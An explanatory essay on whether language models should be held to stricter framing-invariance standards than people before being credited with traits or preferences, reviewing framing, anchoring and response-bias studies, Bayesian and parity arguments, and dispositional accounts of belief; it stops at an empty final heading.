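# Should language models be held to stricter framing invariance than humans?

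## Framing effects, traits and the standard in dispute

A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from describing the same facts differently, for instance as lives saved or as lives lost. Psychologists have studied framing effects in people for more than four decades, and researchers now look for them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results are part of a dispute over what a model's answers are evidence of. When those answers shift with the wording of a question, many researchers conclude that they don't reflect a real trait, belief or preference. But psychologists attribute traits, beliefs and preferences to people even though people's answers also shift with wording.

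The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia read about an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States, and chose between two programmes to combat it. One group read about the people each programme would save, and a separate group read about the people who would die.

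| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, two-in-three chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| "Die" (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-in-three chance that nobody will die, two-in-three chance that all 600 will: 78% |

The two rows describe the same pair of programmes. A programme that saves 200 of 600 people lets 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The expected number of survivors is 200 in every case. The frame gap is the share choosing an option under one framing minus the share choosing it under the other. For the sure option, it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

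Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment did not show any individual answering inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, the shares imply that at least half of the students would have taken the sure option under "saved" and the gamble under "die".

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which says that people judge risky outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. (The theory also says that people weight probabilities unevenly, but the basic explanation doesn't need this.) The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so saving 200 people has more than a third of the value of saving 600, and the sure option looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The word "die" sets the reference point at no deaths, so 400 deaths seem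 more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble looks better. The same way of valuing lives produces both answers, so a change of answer does not by itself show that no stable trait underlies it.

Anchoring and order effects come up in the same debates as framing effects. An anchoring effect occurs when a number mentioned beforehand pulls a later estimate towards it. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) recounts the classic case, a 1974 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a given figure, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the given figure was 10%, and 45% when it was 65%. An order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of questions or options. *Randomness, Not Representation*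 (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports a test in which five models answered survey questions with options running from "very important" to "not at all important", and then with the options reversed. The models changed some of their answers.

Framing invariance, the opposite of a framing effect, means giving the same answer however someone describes the same facts. It is a matter of degree, so a group with a frame gap of 5 points comes closer to it than a group with a gap of 50.

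### What psychologists ask of a measure

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in certain ways. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a cautious person is still cautious while asleep. The word covers beliefs, preferences and values as well as traits, which are broad and lasting dispositions such as conscientiousness or willingness to take risks. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write that psychologists use traits to describe "more or less stable" habits of experience and behaviour. This definition allows for some variation, so a conscientious person need not be punctual every day.

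Since nobody can observe a trait directly, psychologists infer it from answers. Sühr and colleagues give the simplest model of how the two relate:

X = λW + ε

Here W is the trait, X is the set of answers to a questionnaire, λ is how strongly each answer depends on the trait, and ε is everything else that influences the answers, including question wording unrelated to the trait. A good questionnaire has a large λ and a small ε.

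This is why psychologists want a measure to stay the same under irrelevant changes. If two equivalent versions of a questionnaire give unrelated scores, the scores mostly reflect ε. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) calls agreement between equivalent versions parallel-forms reliability. He also notes that, in general, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore correlate at most about 0.63 with the behaviour it is supposed to predict, even if the trait is real. Established human questionnaires usually have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90.

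A good measure has to respond to changes in what it measures as well as stay stable. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees is stable, but it doesn't measure temperature. Lin follows a causal account of validity on which a measure works only if the attribute exists and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A test of willingness to take risks should therefore give different scores to people who differ in that willingness, and a person's choice in the disease problem may reasonably change if the sure option saves 500 people instead of 200. A model that picks the sure option whatever the numbers would have a frame gap of zero, but we would learn very little from its answers about how it weighs risks.

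Irrelevant changes also differ in whether they affect people's answers. Switching from "saved" to "die" does, even though the outcomes stay the same. A neutral change, such as a typo or a new option label, is one that researchers know or assume does not affect people's answers. Lin cites an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. A result like this supports a stronger criticism of models than a framing effect as large as the human one, because it has no human precedent.

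### How researchers test a model

A language model writes its answer in steps, each time computing a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next and then drawing one. The same prompt (the text the model receives) can therefore yield option A on one run and option B on the next. At a temperature setting of 0, the model always takes the most probable word, and at higher settings it draws less probable words more often. Researchers send the same prompt many times, count how often the model picks each option, then change the wording and count again.

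Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six language models for gain-loss framing effects using four scenarios built like the disease problem. They wrote each scenario in a gain and a loss version so that differences between topics would not be mistaken for effects of wording. Each model received each version 30 times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 120 runs per wording. Every run was a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and the position of the safe option was randomized to keep order effects from being mistaken for framing effects. When the models saw only the scenario, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose the safe option in 100% of runs under gain wording and 38% under loss wording, a gap of 62 points. Across the six models, the gap ranged from 27 to 79 points.

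The repetition guards against mistaking chance for an effect. If a model's true share is one half, the share observed in 30 runs will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of how models advise on high-stakes decisions, generated three answers to every prompt for this reason. Answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed much more than repeated answers to the same version did.

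The size of a measured framing effect depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives the safe option a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under the other. At temperature 1 its frame gap is 2 points, which no ordinary experiment would detect. At temperature 0 it switches its answer every time, a gap of 100 points. Several of the studies that critics cite, including the survey experiments of Khan and colleagues, ran mostly at temperature 0, where a very small difference in probability can produce a complete reversal.

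A model's frame gap also differs in kind from the students'. The 50-point gap from 1981 comes from 307 people who each answered once, while GPT-4.1's 62-point gap comes from 240 answers by one system. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a model is a single individual whose answers vary or a population from which each run draws a member, and they find that researchers have treated it both ways. Lin warns against counting 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 independent participants. Equal gaps in a group of people and in a model therefore need not indicate the same amount of inconsistency in any one person or system.

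### The argument from invariance

From results of this sort critics draw a conclusion about what models are. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. A system has a genuine trait only if its answers stay the same when the wording changes and the facts do not.
2. The answers of language models do not stay the same.
3. So language models have no genuine traits.

Versions of both premises appear in the literature. For the first, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, start from the premise that personas, the characters a model presents, are "ultimately meaningful only if they produce stable behaviors". They gave models personality questionnaires in 250 random question orders and with 100 paraphrases of each question. For the second, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that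 models' scores fluctuate over repeated tests and lack the stability that an internal psychological structure gives to people. Some sceptics rely on other evidence. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models and found that their answers did not reproduce the five separate dimensions of human personality.

The first premise is the problem because, read strictly, it would deny traits to people. At least half of the students in the 1981 study, and many physicians, would have had no preference between the two programmes, and anyone whose answers ever changed with the wording would have no attitude to risk. The disease problem was not a fluke, since a 1998 meta-analysis that Chandramouli and Gernand cite found a reliable framing effect across many studies, though its size depended on the task. Tversky and Kahneman themselves wrote of people who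 have a "definite preference" and might have a different one under another frame. Critics charge that models contradict themselves when the framing changes, act against their stated beliefs and give probabilities that break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026) reply in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that people do all of these things.

A defender of the argument could accept the consequence for the disease problem and say that many people have no settled preference between the two programmes. That is plausible for one strange choice but not for traits, because a person whose answer flips may still be more cautious than her neighbour under either wording. The defender could instead restrict the premise to neutral changes. People seem to pass that test more easily. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) cites human studies in which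 reversing the answer options left personality scores unchanged.

The first premise could also require a fair degree of invariance instead of perfect invariance. The second premise would then have to be tested by measurement, and the results differ between models. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for personality in models, found that repeated measurements under neutral conditions varied very little. In *CAPE* (2025), two older GPT models kept their personality profiles when the question order changed, but a Gemini and a Llama model did not. The conclusion follows only if "invariance" means the same thing in both premises, and requiring perfect invariance makes the first premise hard to believe, even though it makes the second easy to establish.

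Researchers who want to repair or replace the argument disagree about the standard. The stricter view holds that models must keep their answers steadier than people do before anyone credits them with a disposition, because a model can produce humanlike answers by imitation. The same-standard view holds that psychologists should tolerate as much sensitivity to wording in models as they do in people. The prediction view holds that answers may change with the framing as long as an observer can predict the answers under one framing from those under others. Smolin and Wilder take an approach similar to the prediction view. They start from a definition by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

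### Having a disposition and being reliable

Whether a model has a disposition is a separate question from whether it is reliable enough to use, though many papers treat the two together. Tosato and colleagues argue that the variability they measured suggests models may lack the foundations for "genuine behavioral consistency", and that it is a safety problem in healthcare and education. The safety claim can hold even if the first claim is false, because a patient who gets a different answer after rephrasing a question has a problem either way. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, varying whether a question named the correct answer or a wrong one. Models with strong average accuracy could have almost no robustness across these variations.

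Either property can also exist without the other. A pocket calculator is reliable but has no preferences. A surgeon who takes more risks whenever a colleague speaks of deaths instead of survivors has a disposition, and its regularity should worry the hospital. Sühr and colleagues conclude that human personality tests are not valid for models, but add that this does not show that models lack any trait that could be described as personality.

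Wording also sways people, which is a good reason not to treat wording effects as proof that a model has no traits. But it is a poor reason to accept those effects in a medical adviser, just as pilots' misjudging height is no reason to accept a faulty altimeter. Lin makes a similar distinction between research that uses a model as a tool and research that studies the model itself. Accuracy and robustness to changes of prompt may be enough for a tool that classifies text, but a claim that a model is anxious or cautious also needs evidence that the word refers to something in the model.

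## The case for holding models to a stricter standard

Supporters of the stricter view, who want models to hold steadier under rewording than people do, can accept that people are inconsistent. Their claim is that the same inconsistency is worse news about a model, because we know less about models to begin with and have more ways of misreading them. (Some would add that limited time and attention excuse people and not models, but the view doesn't depend on this.)

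Lin argues that researchers need more evidence for more ambitious claims. Describing how a model behaves under particular prompts takes the least evidence, claiming that it reproduces human answers takes more, and claiming that its workings explain human thought takes the most. If a questionnaire was validated on people, a model's plausible answers do not show that it is valid for the model too, because "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean". Researchers who ignore this are likely to find what Lin calls "measurement phantoms", statistical regularities that they mistake for psychological ones.

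Other critics have set specific conditions. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposes, as a "necessary condition" for reliable personality self-assessments, that a model's answers must not depend on the order of the options. In surveys of models' cultural values, Khan and colleagues test whether answers are stable, whether a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues also agrees with it on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture.

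### When wording outweighs the trait

If rewording a questionnaire moves the scores as much as real differences between respondents do, a high score reflects the wording at least as much as the respondent. The best evidence that this happens with models comes from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026), which compared 56 models' answers to a 300-question personality inventory with those of 20,993 people.

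The inventory asks about each trait in both directions. For neuroticism, it includes "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a respondent who favours high numbers whatever the question will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the respondent's bias towards high or low numbers, and ε is noise. The value of k is +1 for questions like the first and −1 for questions like the second. Without noise, a respondent's average answer is θ + b on the first kind and 2m − θ + b on the second. Subtracting the second average from the first, halving the result and adding m therefore gives the trait. Averaging the two and subtracting m gives the bias.

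On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier who answers 5 to "I worry about things" and 1 to its reverse has a trait score of 5 and a bias of 0. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. If the questionnaire contained only statements like "I worry about things", the same model would score 4 and look fairly neurotic.

Among people, the two averages correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait, as they should if the trait drives the answers. Among models, the correlations were positive, between +0.61 and +0.81. Response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number for every question, but the correlations stayed positive without them. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not statistically significant. Proprietary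 models did better. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also found that they could produce a personality profile for a model by choosing which questions to include.

The problem goes back to at least 2023, when Sühr and colleagues measured the same tendency to agree, using a different scale, in three models and about a million people. The average human bias was close to zero. GPT-4 was more biased than 89% of the people, and the biases of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than twice as large as GPT-4's.

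The 81–90% figure, however, describes differences between models and is weak evidence of how steady any one model is. Developers train many models towards a similar helpful character. If 56 models had nearly the same level of a trait, even a modest bias would account for most of the variation between them. A thermometer that can be off by half a degree can't reliably rank healthy patients by temperature, but it can still detect a fever. The trait scores count against this charitable reading, because they clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, where a respondent who ignored the content of the questions would also score.

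Tosato and colleagues measured how much individual models' answers varied, collecting more than 2 million answers, mostly at temperature 0. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answers to single questions on a five-point scale had standard deviations above 0.3 points. Reasoning step by step made the answers more variable. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made answers less variable in models above 50 billion parameters but much more variable in smaller ones.

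Whether 0.3 points is a lot depends on whether a model's answers vary independently. One of the questionnaires has 44 questions for five traits, or about nine per trait. If the answers to nine questions vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is only 0.3/√9 = 0.1 points. If they all move together, it remains 0.3. Tosato and colleagues showed that models are unsteady, but they did not show that people would be steadier. They compared the models' average scores with published human norms and did not give people the questionnaire in 250 different orders.

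An older study, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), found evidence to the contrary. It collected 2,500 sets of personality scores from a model under varied prompts and question orders. On all five traits, the scores varied less than scores do between people.

These results are compatible because each compares the effect of wording with something different. Changing the wording may shift a model's agreeableness score by less than the differences between people but more than the differences between models. A researcher could then reasonably conclude that the model describes itself as more agreeable than most people describe themselves, but not that it is more agreeable than a rival model. So the argument is strong against rankings of models and weaker against the claim that a model has any trait.

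### Imitation as a rival explanation

Language models learn to predict text that includes personality questionnaires, discussions of their results, and the words of many real and fictional people. Lin points out that questions from a standard inventory appear word for word on the web. A model may endorse "I feel anxious in social situations" because those words often occur together, even if nothing in the model resembles anxiety. Job applicants sometimes fake their answers too, but we seldom have to consider whether a person is reciting a typical respondent's answers with no disposition behind them. A model might be doing this, so a test has to rule it out.

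Testing for framing invariance helps detect the simplest kind of imitation, in which a model has memorised the usual answer to a familiar question. Unfamiliar wording should often stop the model from giving the memorised answer, whereas a standing disposition should carry over. This is a reason to require consistent answers across wordings from a model, even when psychologists wouldn't bother to check for them in a person.

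A strict invariance test doesn't help much if the model is imitating a consistent character. When Tosato and colleagues told models to answer as a Buddhist monk, their answers varied less than when they answered as an ordinary assistant. The monk would therefore do better on such a test than the assistant, although the monk is the clearer case of imitation.

Models can also keep describing themselves the same way while their behaviour changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned personas to models and followed them through long conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the models' self-reports changed by 0.2 points or less on average, but observers saw the most strongly marked personas fade, with ratings falling by between 2.7 and 4 points depending on the prompt format. So researchers need to test something other than steadiness to rule out imitation.

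### The missing track record

A person's questionnaire is rarely the only evidence about her. If a woman describes herself as cautious, friends who have seen her drive and years of bank records can help show whether she is, so one inconsistent answer doesn't matter much. A newly released model has no comparable history, and its self-reports may not match what it does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports such a mismatch, although Tosato and colleagues cite several experiments in which models' self-reports did correlate with their behaviour.

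Bayes' rule shows how this difference could justify different standards. Let D be the claim that a system has some disposition, and suppose the system passes a test. The probability of D after the pass is:

P(D | pass) = P(pass | D) × P(D) / [P(pass | D) × P(D) + P(pass | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the prior, the probability of D before the test. The numbers below are all invented. Suppose that 90% of systems with the disposition pass a lenient test, as do 45% of those without it, and that the figures for a strict test are 60% and 10%. The prior is 20% for a model, because we know little about it, and 90% for a person, because of the track record.

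| | Model (prior 20%) | Person (prior 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the lenient test | 33% | 95% |
| Fails the lenient test | 4% | 62% |
| Passes the strict test | 60% | 98% |
| Fails the strict test | 10% | 80% |

In the model's column, 200 of every 1,000 models have the disposition and 800 don't. The lenient test passes 180 of the 200 and 360 of the 800, so only a third of the models that pass have the disposition. The strict test passes 120 and 80, so 60% of those that pass have it. For the person, the lenient test is enough, and the strict test adds only three percentage points. A psychologist who accepts the lenient test for people but insists on the strict one for models is therefore not being inconsistent, because she could be applying the same rule of evidence, such as "believe it when it is more likely than not", to cases with different priors.

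The strict test wrongly fails 80 of the 200 models that have the disposition. A model that fails has a 10% chance of having it, which is lower than the prior of 20% but well above zero. So failing a strict test can justify a critic in withholding belief that the model has the disposition, but not in concluding that the model lacks it, which is the inference critics most often make too quickly.

The prior is also open to dispute. Developers cultivate a model's dispositions in training and publish specifications of its intended values and personality, as Meyer and colleagues note, which gives some reason to expect a disposition before any test. Researchers can also build a track record for a model quickly by running it on thousands of varied tasks in a day, which they can't do with a person. The third argument is therefore strongest for a new model that researchers have tested only with questionnaires,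 and it weakens as other evidence comes in.

### More evidence or more invariance

Even if the prior is low, it doesn't follow that models must show more invariance. A low prior calls for more evidence, and steadier answers are only one source of it. Suppose researchers have three different lenient tests, each with the invented pass rates of 90% for systems with the disposition and 45% for those without it. If the results are independent within each group, about 73% of systems with the disposition would pass all three (0.9³), as would about 9% of those without it (0.45³). Passing all three would raise the probability that a model has the disposition from 20% to 67%. The strict test raised it only to 60% and also rejected more of the models that had the disposition.

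The hard part is making the tests independent. Three sets of paraphrases of one questionnaire would probably not be independent, since a model that imitates a steady character could pass them all for the same reason. A questionnaire, a series of choices with consequences inside a task, and a measurement of the model's internal workings would come closer to independence.

Strictness alone also doesn't make a test better. The strict test in the example does better because few systems without the disposition pass it. Suppose that demanding greater invariance cut the pass rate to 60% for systems with the disposition but left it at 45% for those without it, because consistent imitators handle rewording just as well as before. Passing would then raise the probability that the model has the disposition from 20% to only 25%, a smaller increase than the lenient test gave. The case of the Buddhist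 monk suggests that some invariance tests may be like this.

One source of evidence beyond the answers themselves is the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while it processes text. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use them to score a trait in three steps:

1. They prompt a model to display the trait and then to avoid it, and average its activations in each condition. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of activations.
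2. They measure how far along this direction the model's activations lie under a neutral prompt, from 0 (avoiding the trait) to 1 (displaying it).
3. A second model rates the trait in the prompted responses from 0 to 100, and they place the neutral score between the two average ratings according to that distance.

For example, if the average ratings were 10 and 90 and the neutral activations lay a quarter of the way from the low end to the high end, the score would be 10 + 0.25 × (90 − 10) = 30. Ma and colleagues report that these scores are much more stable than questionnaire scores when the questions or the assigned role change. This stability makes the scores useful but doesn't establish what they measure. The direction comes from prompts that tell the model to act out the trait, so it might represent acting agreeable rather than a standing tendency to be agreeable. A researcher would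 still have to show that the scores predict what the model does in new situations.

### One adviser for millions

A practical argument for a stricter standard also applies, whether or not models have dispositions. A widely used model advises millions of people, so if it is swayed by wording, it can affect far more people than a doctor with the same flaw. Tosato and colleagues warn of instabilities that "systematically compound across millions of interactions".

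The worry is about correlated errors. Suppose that the advice of each of n advisers is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and that ρ is the correlation between any two advisers' errors. The variance of their average error is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If 100 advisers make independent errors (ρ = 0), each with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points, the standard deviation of their average error is 1 point, because most of the errors cancel. If all 100 are copies of one model and make the same error (ρ = 1), the standard deviation stays at 10 points.

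But human framing errors aren't independent either. The Stanford and British Columbia students shifted the same way on the disease problem, and a thousand doctors who all read about deaths instead of survivors may well err in the same direction. Averaging their judgments wouldn't remove the error they share. The argument from scale is stronger when it is about who chooses the words. If one company builds a medical assistant that always states the chance of failure, every patient who uses it gets advice under the same framing, whereas a thousand doctors will describe the odds in different ways.

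*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* measures how much such a choice can matter. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which a person was deciding whether to take a consequential step. They set the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and stated either that chance or the chance that the outcome would not happen. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. Restating the probability changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33.4% for GPT-5.

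Only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and in 92% of these, the loss wording turned an "uncertain" into a "no" or a "yes" into an "uncertain". These changes are milder than contradictory advice, but they matter because a patient who hears "uncertain" might well act differently from one who hears "no". In a follow-up with three models, answers disagreed 34.3% of the time when the wording changed, compared with 7.1% by chance alone.

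Leading questions can also change a model's answers. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 54,756 questions built from 756 cases. In one legal case, whose correct category is "courts", a customer wants to bring a small claim against a national chain and doesn't know whom to name. Some versions ask whether this is a courts question, others ask whether it is a consumer question, and others state that it is not a courts question and ask the model to agree. The facts stay the same, but the wording adds a hint. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 70–90% of the time when the question named the correct answer, 55–62% when it named none, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one.

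Kim and colleagues also counted the cases in which a model answered every version correctly. All nine models scored 0% on yes-or-no questions, but each case had about 63 such versions, and a model that was right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would almost never get all 63 right. The multiple-choice results are more informative, because the models answered every version correctly in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases, far more than independent errors would produce. Changes in wording easily altered the models' answers on some cases but not on others, so a user can't infer from a good answer to one case that the next will be equally robust. All nine were open models with at most 70 billion parameters and had to answer at once without reasoning, so the figures are limited evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

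Neither study tested human advisers on the same questions, so neither shows that models are worse. The case for a stricter standard here rests on how many people are affected and how easily a developer can reduce the problem. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, stating both the probability of success and the probability of failure in the prompt cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of chance variation. Telling the models to work out the missing probability themselves cut it only to 22.8%. A developer can make almost the same correction for every user of a model by editing one line of text, which a hospital can't do for a thousand doctors. The correction would make the advice more consistent but not necessarily better, since a model can give the same bad recommendation under both wordings. It would also leave the model itself unchanged, so steadier answers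 wouldn't be evidence that the model's attitude to risk had become more settled.

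## The case for holding models and people to the same standard

Supporters of the same-standard view rely on a parity argument:

1. A framing effect does not by itself show that a person lacks a disposition.
2. The same evidence should count the same way for a model, unless models and people differ in some relevant respect.
3. So, unless someone can name such a difference, a framing effect does not by itself show that a model lacks a disposition.

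The conclusion removes one reason for denying that models have dispositions, but it is not evidence that they have any. A critic can accept it and still think nobody has shown that a chatbot is cautious.

The argument is also compatible with a lower prior for models. In the invented example of the strict test, failing it lowered the probability of a disposition from 20% to 10% for the model and from 90% to 80% for the person. Both failures multiplied the odds by about 0.44, from 1:4 to 1:9 for the model and from 9:1 to 4:1 for the person. Parity is the claim that this multiplier is the same for models and people, whatever their priors. To defeat the argument, a critic has to show that the multiplier is lower for models, meaning that a framing effect is stronger evidence of a missing disposition in a model than in a person.

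Some of the differences that critics point to don't justify a stricter standard for models. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that tests designed for people make assumptions that can fail for AI systems, which may memorise answers or exploit shortcuts. If so, consistent answers are weaker evidence for a disposition in a model than in a person, but it doesn't follow that inconsistent answers are stronger evidence against one.

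### Measuring machines against idealised people

Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that comparisons with people are often unfair to machines. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes a bias he calls anthropofabulation, in which critics judge machines or animals against an inflated picture of human abilities. One of his examples is the complaint that neural networks are black boxes whose decisions nobody can explain. People often can't identify the true causes of their own decisions either. In choice blindness experiments, people choose an option, and after a distraction the experimenter presents a different one as their choice. Most people readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the swap.

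A critic can easily make the same mistake about framing by comparing a model with an imagined person who has settled preferences about epidemics. Buckner's cases are mostly image classifiers and game-playing programs, and he deliberately leaves language aside. He allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people, but treats that as a separate question from whether a comparison is fair.

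Even when people and machines behave differently, the difference may be superficial. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does on a given occasion (its performance). A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". When comparing the two, Firestone recommends placing human limits on machines, placing machine limits on humans, or adapting the task to each.

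Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but networks confidently label them as, say, a crossword puzzle. The networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone limited people in a similar way, by making them choose from a short list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. The disease problem also forces a choice. A respondent who thinks the two programmes equally good still has to pick one, and the wording may then decide which. Researchers could check this by offering both people and models a "no preference" option.

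Holding models and people to the same standard doesn't excuse every failure by a model, as a case Firestone describes shows. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Visual acuity didn't explain the failure, and people and machines had the same two labels to choose from, so he concludes that the difference is probably deep. Excuses for a model's framing effect should be checked in the same way. If someone blames the effect on a feature of the test, removing that feature should shrink the effect.

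Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the criticism to language models. Psychologists recognise that one student can pass an exam by cheating and another can fail from nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf argue that language model researchers almost always look for the first kind of error and ignore the second. They use "auxiliary oversight" to describe the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something incidental may have caused it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts "holding models to standards that humans would not meet either" as a form of anthropocentric bias.

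Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example is a dispute over grammar. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those in the human experiment.

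A researcher can treat people and models evenly by discounting incidental errors in both or by counting them in both. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes both options for grammar and notes that counting human errors makes sense only if the experimental conditions match. Discounting errors only for people is hard to defend without a further reason.

However, most of this literature is about abilities, and tests of ability have correct answers. "Every child has studied" is correct and "every child have studied" is not, so a researcher can tell a slip from a display of competence. The disease problem has no correct answer, so if a respondent takes the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other, nobody can say which choice reveals the real preference and which is the slip. The distinction between competence and performance explains why a bad result needn't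 disprove an ability, but extending it to traits and preferences requires an account of what having them means.

### Having a disposition to a degree

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that to believe something is to match closely enough the pattern of dispositions we associate with that belief. A woman who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, to look there when she wants one, and to feel surprised if she finds none. No single disposition in the pattern is necessary or sufficient. The more of the pattern she fits, and the more central those parts are, the more accurate it is to say she has the belief. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, extends the account to desires, values and other attitudes, and argues that they have the same structure as personality traits. A person is extraverted, for example,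 if she fits the pattern for extraversion well enough.

On this account, a person can partly believe something. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats words such as "anarquista" as masculine when she speaks about a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about it, but we should not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. Schwitzgebel argues that once we have described what she does in each situation, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

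Suppose a student would take the sure option when the outcomes are described as people "saved", and the gamble when they are described as people who will "die". Neither choice has to be a mistake, and it may be wrong to say either that she prefers the sure programme or that she has no leaning towards it. The argument from invariance assumes that a trait is either present or absent, and on Schwitzgebel's account that assumption is false for both people and models.

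The account also gives a way to judge how much a framing effect matters. Some departures from a pattern don't count against a belief. Joe may know that there is beer in his fridge but keep quiet because he doesn't want to share it. Schwitzgebel thinks that no strict rule separates excusable departures from the rest, but he considers how wide a range of circumstances the pattern breaks down in and how much those circumstances matter. Suppose a woman insures everything, saves a third of her income and never drives in snow, but takes the gamble when a question mentions deaths. We would still call her cautious, because the exception is narrow. If her caution came and went with the typeface of the question, we would have little reason to call her cautious.

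Holding models to the same standard as people excuses a weakness only where people share it, so it can still lead to a harsh verdict. Oh and Demberg found that one model's moral preferences often reversed when they relabelled the options, a problem that could affect any question, since any question's labels can be changed. A person who behaved like that would puzzle us too, and we would hesitate to say that she had moral preferences.

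Consciousness might be a relevant difference between models and people, but it has nothing to do with framing. Schwitzgebel's 2000 account treats feelings such as surprise as a central part of the pattern for a belief. A model without experiences would lack that part even if its answers were perfectly steady. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel later proposed the term "belief*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness, and he expects that people will find it practical to describe some AI systems this way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats our ordinary habit of attributing mental states as a reason, though one that other evidence can override, to credit models with undemanding states such as beliefs and desires, and it recommends more caution about consciousness.

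Other philosophers reject the dispositional account altogether, including Moore and Botterill (2023) in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. On the main rival view, believing something means having a representation of it stored in the mind, ready for use in reasoning. Schwitzgebel replies with a story about aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan to get more molybdenum and are pleased when they do. We would naturally say that they value molybdenum more than gold, even without knowing how their minds work. A critic can resist this intuition, but the rival view doesn't support a double standard either. If beliefs are stored representations, answers to questions are indirect evidence of them in both people and models, and inconsistent answers from either might come from a fault in expressing a steady belief.

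### One model and many people

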